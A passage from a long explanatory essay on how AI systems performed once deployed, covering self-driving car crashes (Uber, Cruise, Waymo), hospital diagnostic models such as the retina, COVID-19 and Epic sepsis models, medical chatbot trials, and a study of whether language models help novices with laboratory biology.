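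When companies forecast robotaxis for 2020, engineers had long known that a few million test miles could not show that a car was less likely than a person to kill someone. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the RAND report leaves out aerospace research on this problem, published almost a quarter of a century earlier by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini.

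### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Shortly before 10 pm, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
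| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternating | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | directly in the car's way |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Each change left it with a single position, which was not enough to show that she was walking steadily across the road, so it relied on how objects of each type usually move. When it labeled her a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that she would continue along her lane and pass beside the car, and when it labeled her an unknown object, it treated her as stationary.

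The software never labelled her a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that it could not classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. In the NTSB's slightly different account, the software could recognise such pedestrians but assigned them no goal, so it would predict that they were crossing only if it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' summary that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

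The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, traveling at almost 45 mph. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, the car would have needed roughly 140 feet to stop, so a correct prediction at that moment would have saved the pedestrian.

When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her. When the delay ended, a crash was unavoidable. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

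The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for most of the last six seconds. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether they were watching the road. It also turned off Volvo's collision-avoidance system during tests. So Uber relied on a person to notice a rare emergency after long stretches with nothing to do, which people do badly.

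Uber had restricted the test to an 11.2-mile loop that it had mapped in advance, but it was ordinary for pedestrians to cross between junctions there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and bricks on the median looked like a path across it, despite signs telling people not to cross. At the investigators' request, the city later counted pedestrians there for a day and recorded 66.

Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it. In 2020 it sold its self-driving project to Aurora, a company Urmson had co-founded. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

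### Cruise, 2 October 2023

In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision. But according to an engineering review that Cruise commissioned, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the woman. A human driver would very probably have known that someone was under the car, or got out to look.

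California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Cruise could correct the technical fault that the collision exposed, but its handling of the collision lost it regulators' trust, which was harder to restore.

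### Waymo and the present services

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix. By September 2025, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. By February 2026, the company was serving six American metropolitan areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami) and reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week.

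Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published the main peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities, and 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few serious crashes. In a study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had two claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

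The human figures are partly estimates, because people often don't report minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even light contact. This difference in reporting probably makes Waymo look worse than it should for minor crashes and matters less for serious ones. Waymo's involvement in the research is a reason for caution, but the company publishes its crash data, so outsiders can check much of the work. The difference in injuries is too large for these problems to explain easily.

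Waymo's 127 million miles cannot show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. At the national rate for human drivers in the RAND calculation, a fleet would have about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and one no safer than the average driver would have about a one in four chance of having none. At least two crashes involving Waymo cars in 2025 were fatal, though in both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo. The national rate also includes rural roads and fast highways, where Waymo had hardly carried passengers before November 2025.

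Waymo's recalls, which mostly consist of software updates, show which problems remained:

- In December 2023, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted which way it would go.
- Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 because of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers.
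- In December 2025, it recalled more than 3,000 cars that might illegally pass stopped school buses. Austin's school district had recorded further violations after an earlier software update.

US regulators opened an investigation into the school-bus violations. Passing a school bus seldom injures anyone, so comparing crash rates would not have revealed this problem. The regulators opened another investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries.

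Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began removing the employee from some cars in January 2026. It has released much less detail about its crashes than Waymo, and its fleet has driven far fewer miles without staff on board. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, which put it on a similar scale to Waymo. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis there, and WeRide has a service in Abu Dhabi. The Chinese companies have published little that would allow a similar comparison with human drivers.

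### How the results finally transferred

Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has mapped in detail. *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* traces this use of maps to the Urban Challenge, where they helped vehicles anticipate where others would go and which way to look at a junction. A map supplies some of the expectations that Cummings thought cars lacked. If the software knows where a stop sign should be, a branch in front of it matters less. John McCarthy made a related point in 1973, when he said that automatic aircraft landing worked because airports prepared the runway. Waymo can't clear the streets, but it can choose which ones to use and suspend service in bad weather.

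Remote workers also help the cars. In an unclear situation, a Waymo car can request advice from a remote worker, who may suggest a route around an obstacle. Waymo says the car still does the driving. It told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for roughly 3,000 cars. Cruise had used such help more heavily. Its chief executive said in 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time, close to the share of the road that Navlab had left to its passengers in 1995. But Navlab needed people on board because they had to take the wheel at once, whereas a car that can stop safely and wait for advice does not.

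Waymo expanded slowly. In a new area it usually began with safety drivers, then carried its own employees without them, and only later admitted the public. It added fast highways only after years of experience on city streets. This let it find rare problems while few of its cars were on the road. Carrying passengers also let it accumulate far more miles than Google's test fleet, although its total of 127 million by September 2025 was still less than half of Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million. Waymo gathered much of the evidence for its safety by running the service, so members of the public bore some of the risk before the evidence was complete.

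Success in one city does not guarantee success in the next, especially one with heavy snow or different driving habits. It is also unclear how much the service depends on the remote workers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were slow, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. The RAND formula treats each mile as an independent trial. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently, but thousands of cars with the same software and support staff can all fail at the same time.

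## Diagnostic models in hospitals and clinics

MYCIN's builders had to write down specialists' rules one at a time. By the 2010s, developers could train a neural network on thousands of stored cases with known diagnoses and test it on thousands more within hours. Many models scored very well in their developers' tests, including early ones for eye disease, COVID-19 and sepsis. The models for these conditions later ran into different problems, and only the eye model stayed about as accurate on new patients.

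### Photographs of the retina

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. Health services therefore photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and refer anyone with signs of serious damage to a specialist.

In 2016, *JAMA*, an American medical journal, published Google researchers' test of a neural network for grading these photographs. The network's *area under the curve* (AUC) was 0.991 on one set of stored photographs and 0.990 on another.

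A diagnostic model usually gives each case a score, and somebody chooses a threshold above which a case counts as positive. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick people who score above the threshold. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people who score below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, and the curve shows this exchange at every possible threshold. If $s$ is the model's score, the area under the curve is

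$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(\text{sick}) > s(\text{healthy})\big),$$

the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.991 means that the network would rank such a pair correctly about 99 times in 100. On the larger set of photographs, one threshold gave a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 93.4%.

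These figures cover only photographs good enough to grade in full, which excludes more than a tenth of the larger set.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports a harder test, on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. Measured against the grades of an international panel of retina specialists, the network detected 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while human graders detected 74%. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against their 98%. The network had passed external validation in another country, but this set, too, contained only gradable photographs.

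Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when Thai clinics used the network. They observed work at eleven clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai (Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*) and interviewed the nurses. Under the existing procedure, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. They found that nurses varied in how well they assessed the photographs, so there was a real problem for the network to solve.

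The network did not grade a photograph for disease if the image quality fell below a set threshold. Clinics could not always darken a room, and some photographs came out too dim or blurred. Clinics also had to send the photographs over the internet, so a slow connection delayed screening. Patients whose photographs were rejected might have to see a specialist at a distant hospital, even if their eyes were healthy.

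Refusing to grade a poor photograph is sensible, because a guess could miss disease. But it shifts work to the clinic and the patient, which the accuracy figures don't reflect. Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening and 7.8% have disease that needs a referral, the share in the larger *JAMA* set. At the threshold above, the network would refer about 137 people, 76 of them correctly. If it rejected one photograph in ten at random, and the clinic referred those patients too, referrals would rise to about 223. Almost all of the additional patients would be healthy, but the network's published sensitivity and specificity would not change. In practice the rejections would be a little less wasteful, since a cataract can spoil a photograph and may itself need treatment.

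The network's accuracy did transfer to Thai clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports on 7,651 patients screened there between December 2018 and March 2020. The network gave its results immediately, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a precaution. The network was right about vision-threatening retinopathy in 94.7% of cases. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, including people with signs of disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, notes that this was the network's first real-time use within the national programme.

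This prospective study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the network saved anyone's sight. It also could not show how safely a clinic could use the network without a specialist checking each image.

### What the COVID-19 models learned

Google's researchers had several years to test their network. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, other groups rushed to train models that could detect it in chest X-rays and CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images). Laboratory tests for the virus were scarce in many places, and hospitals already had X-ray machines.

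Michael Roberts and colleagues searched for papers on models for diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images, covering January to early October 2020. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and 62 after checking their quality, according to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*. They judged that none of the 62 models was of potential clinical use. Some groups had trained and tested a model on the same data. Others had used public collections that had merged over time, so nobody could reproduce the results. Several had taken their COVID-19 images from adults and their other images from children, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

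DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed how this kind of mistake happens. They copied the methods of recent papers and trained networks on similar data.

1. They took their positive images from a public repository of 408 X-rays, gathered from the figures in scientific papers and from websites. Their negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital.
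2. The two sources differed in ways unrelated to the disease. The letters marking the patient's left or right side were in different styles, and patients' shoulders tended to be higher in the positive images.
3. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors. Any feature that revealed an image's source also revealed its label, so the network could reduce its errors by using the lettering as well as by using signs of disease in the lungs.
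4. The test images came from the same two sources, so the shortcut still worked and the network scored well.
5. At a new hospital, the style of lettering had no connection with COVID-19, and the score dropped.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second dataset, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. They tested each group of networks on new images from its own sources and then on the other dataset. One group's AUC dropped from 0.992 to 0.76, and the other's from 0.995 to 0.70. They had expected the Spanish images to be safer, but the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections were from different periods. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* mentions a study by Pedrosa and colleagues that also found high scores within a dataset and much lower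 ones between datasets.

The models lost about half of their advantage over guessing when their AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the fall removed 0.232 of a 0.492 advantage. Allen School (2021), a news article from the researchers' department at the University of Washington, overstates the drop by saying that the models' accuracy was reduced by half, which would mean half as many correct answers.

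DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the drop. Large networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, but simpler models did no better. X-rays chosen for scientific papers might also show unusually obvious disease, whereas the Spanish hospitals counted everyone with a positive laboratory test. The drop remained when the researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

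The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. They made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the lettering, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Saliency maps suggest which features matter but don't prove it, so the researchers also edited some images and measured how the network's output changed.

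Researchers swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's output was in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to COVID-19. The new marker raised the negative image's log odds from −13.86 to −0.01, which changed the probability from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of almost 99%, so the network was using other features as well. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to nearly 1%. These results come from only a few images, but they show that irrelevant details can change the output enormously.

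This shortcut is harder to remove than the one in Sagawa and colleagues' bird pictures, because their training data included a few exceptions to learn from. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, the data contain no exceptions. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the Allen School that the usual correction methods do not work when the association is perfect.

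External validation can also miss a shortcut. If men test positive more often than women at both the old and the new hospital, a network that recognises sex will appear to detect some COVID-19 at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that in images from new hospitals, networks could still recognise patients' sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. So even the external scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may partly reflect shortcuts.

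The COVID-19 models failed external validation, but there is little evidence that they harmed patients. Alex DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests for the virus. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for anything except research.

### One alarm in eight

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), so an early warning could save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Doctors did not have to type anything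 in, which removed one of the main obstacles to using MYCIN. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays. For 1,000 stays, this gives:

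| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alarms are correct, or about one in eight. The share of alarms that are correct is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). If $\pi$ is the share of patients with the disease,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)} .$$

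The rounded figures give 0.0231 / (0.0231 + 0.1581), or 12.7%. Wong and colleagues reported 12%, because the exact share of stays with sepsis was 6.6% (2,552 of 38,455).

The false alarms outnumber the correct ones partly because sepsis is rare. The model flags 33% of patients with sepsis and only 17% of those without it, but 93% of patients do not have sepsis. Disease was almost as rare in Google's larger set of retina photographs, at 7.8%, yet the same formula gives a PPV of about 56% there. The odds of disease after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is about 15 for the retina network and just under 2 for the sepsis model.

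The model also had a *negative predictive value* of 95%, meaning that 95% of patients without an alarm did not have sepsis. This was only slightly better than assuming that no patient had sepsis, which would have been right about 93% of the time.

Wong and colleagues also checked how often the model identified patients whom doctors had not already treated. Only 7% of sepsis patients had both an alarm and a delay in receiving antibiotics. As with Watson for Oncology, the model could improve care only where it alerted doctors to something they had not already acted on.

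### The dispute with Epic and the revised model

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came partly from a disagreement over what counts as sepsis, which Epic had defined using hospital billing codes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought these codes were too imprecise, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. He thought that what mattered to patients and hospitals was when sepsis began. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay, but a warning is useful only if it comes before doctors notice the sepsis.

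Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the sepsis model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that raises its score after the order will look accurate in stored records but give the doctor little new information. This resembles the side markers in the X-rays, except that antibiotics are really connected with the disease.

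The Epic sepsis model's results also varied from place to place. Published AUCs for its first version in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The model did worse at hospitals that may have needed the most help. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

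Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It used a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic let each hospital adjust it to local records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version.

The 2026 evaluation followed both versions through 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems. The second version did better at every site. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the first version's was between 0.65 and 0.84. The researchers compared sites at the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity:

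| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. At Michigan, the share of correct alarms was barely higher than the 12% found in 2021. The second version detected a larger share of cases there, 60% compared with 33%, although the two studies defined and counted cases somewhat differently.

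Even these percentages overstate how useful the alarms would seem on a ward. They count each patient once, from the first score above the threshold, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If doctors checked the patient every time the score was above the threshold, they would make 24 to 69 checks, depending on the site, for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alarms for eight hours, which reduces the number of alarms but does not make any individual alarm more reliable.

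The second version could still give useful warning. At the four sites, the median correct alarm came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. But the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt those orders, which makes it more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the sites switched versions, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

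The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a rival model developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, has stronger evidence on that point. Wong and colleagues note that its published accuracy is generally higher than they found for Epic's second version. In a study at five hospitals, patients whose doctors confirmed a TREWS alarm within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than patients whose doctors took longer. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they did not randomize response times. A doctor may respond faster when the ward is quiet or the diagnosis is clear, which could also improve a patient's chances.

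### Patients missing from the scores

Developers' choices about which patients to count affected all of these scores. Google's accuracy figures left out people whose photographs the network could not grade. The COVID-19 datasets lacked negative images from the sources that supplied the positive ones. In Epic's first test, the model could get credit for patients whose doctors had already noticed the infection.

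The 2026 sepsis evaluation also has a gap of this kind, which it discloses. On Epic's advice, it ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. The model detected 60% of the rest, or only about 42% of all sepsis cases at the hospital.

Evaluating the retina network therefore required following every patient who came for screening, including those with poor photographs, and recording how many made an unnecessary trip. Beede and colleagues recommend both observing clinics and running prospective studies of accuracy before widespread use. For COVID-19, researchers needed positive and negative images taken in the same way at the same hospitals. They also needed to edit suspected shortcuts in the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did, because a model might score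 well at a second hospital by using the same shortcut. A test of the sepsis model had to exclude predictions made after a doctor had begun to act, and each hospital had to repeat the test on its own patients.

Those changes would have produced more realistic measures of accuracy, but a randomised trial is still the best way to find out whether a model improves care. Even alarms can be tested this way. Yasir Tarabichi, who co-wrote the 2026 evaluation, had earlier led a trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, where staff gave antibiotics sooner when a sepsis alarm notified both doctors and pharmacists. A much larger trial, in Swedish breast screening, randomly assigned women to have their X-rays read with or without AI.

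## Language models that pass exams and the people who use them

The retina network in Thailand's clinics used photographs a nurse had taken, and Epic's sepsis model used hospital records, but a medical chatbot has only what its user types. Chatbots run on large language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text, using enormous amounts of it, and then train to answer questions and follow instructions. These models now pass medical licensing exams easily, but people who consult them about an illness do much worse than one would expect from the exam scores.

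### What an exam question supplies

MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. The pass mark for people is about 60%. When researchers released MedQA in 2020, the best system answered 36.7% of the American questions correctly. A version of Google's PaLM model reached 67.6% in December 2022, and Google's Med-Gemini reached 91.1% in 2024.

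A typical medical exam question gives the patient's age, the symptoms in the order they appeared, the findings of an examination and perhaps some test results. Whoever wrote it knew the diagnosis, so they included the facts that matter and put them in medical language. Patients have to describe their symptoms themselves. Someone with a terrible headache may not think to mention a stiff neck, or may spend most of the conversation on a stressful week at work.

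*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap". Doctors close the gap by taking a history, but in an exam question most of that work has already been done. History-taking is a large part of diagnosis. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

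A multiple-choice exam question also includes the right answer among several wrong ones. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports that most of the models' accuracy on such questions comes from the answer choices. In one of its tests, models and junior doctors questioned a simulated patient in each of 60 difficult cases and then named the diagnosis without any options. The doctors were right in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, although the models took about twelve turns on average and the doctors about seven.

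### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford that tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

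Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group provided 600 answers.

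The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, with the same two questions. The table compares those results with how often each model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
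| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. This was significantly worse than the control group, although the paper's abstract describes it as no better. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of roughly 45%. The chatbot groups and the control group did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

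Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that researchers should evaluate AI by the change it makes in what a person can do. In its simplest form, that is

$$U = C_{\text{with}} - C_{\text{without}},$$

where $C$ is the person's success at the task with and without the system. For naming conditions, a model that scored about 95% alone had a $U$ of roughly minus ten percentage points, compared with people's usual sources. For choosing the level of care, $U$ was close to zero.

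Part of the drop from 95% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while chatbots tend to name several when asked directly. The scoring method doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, whose answers the researchers scored the same way.

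The models were also much worse at choosing the level of care than at naming conditions, even when given the full scenario. The level of care matters more to a patient at home, who needs to know whether to go to hospital and can leave the diagnosis to a doctor. So even if people had communicated perfectly with the models, many would still have received the wrong advice.

On the Oxford Internet Institute's website, Bean and colleagues sum up the trial more bluntly, writing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial's results support this for identifying medical conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care.

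### Where the information went

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Participants included one in at most 34.5% of their final answers. They therefore kept a relevant condition in no more than about half the cases where a model had mentioned one, and in fewer if some participants thought of the condition themselves.

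The second loss lowered the success rate more. If participants had told the chatbot everything, so that it mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, but had still kept only half of these suggestions, they would have succeeded in about 48% of cases, which is about as good as using a search engine. If they had instead kept every relevant condition the chatbots mentioned, they would have succeeded in about 69%.

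To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of these participants added symptoms later, either when the model asked or unprompted. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards one explanation. One participant held information back to test the model's suggestions.

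The models also made mistakes. In two cases, the model focused on a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In two others, it gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant added details. One model gave somebody in Britain an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In the most serious example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

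Participants who received a correct suggestion still had to recognise it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Medical training may not be enough to solve this. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

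### Why the usual tests missed it

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have predicted the result by scoring the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were almost unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

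Developers often use a second language model to play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues also did this, using GPT-4o. They gave it a scenario and told it that it had no medical knowledge, should use everyday language and must not invent symptoms. It then consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario and answered the same two questions as the participants.

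The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice the human rate. They were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Real people differ in what they notice, how they describe it and how much they trust the reply, and one model playing every patient apparently did not reproduce that variation.

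The simulation could still have been useful if it had shown which scenarios people would find hard. For the level of care, it did so only weakly, since in scenarios where simulated patients did ten percentage points better, real ones did two or three points better on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real results. *MedRoundsQA* presents controlled tests with simulated patients as a step before expensive human studies. Such tests may identify models that question patients badly, but the Oxford result is a reason not to read the 27% in *MedRoundsQA* as an estimate of how a model would do with real patients.

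### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Oxford participants earned £2.25 each and had no training, so they had little reason or opportunity to learn to use a chatbot well. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave people much more time and tested whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that could be used in medicine but also in a biological attack. The best models already outscored experts on written biology tests, including questions about solving problems in the laboratory.

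The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave each of them four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

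Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). This is no evidence of a benefit, but nine successes are too few to provide much evidence against one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

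The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

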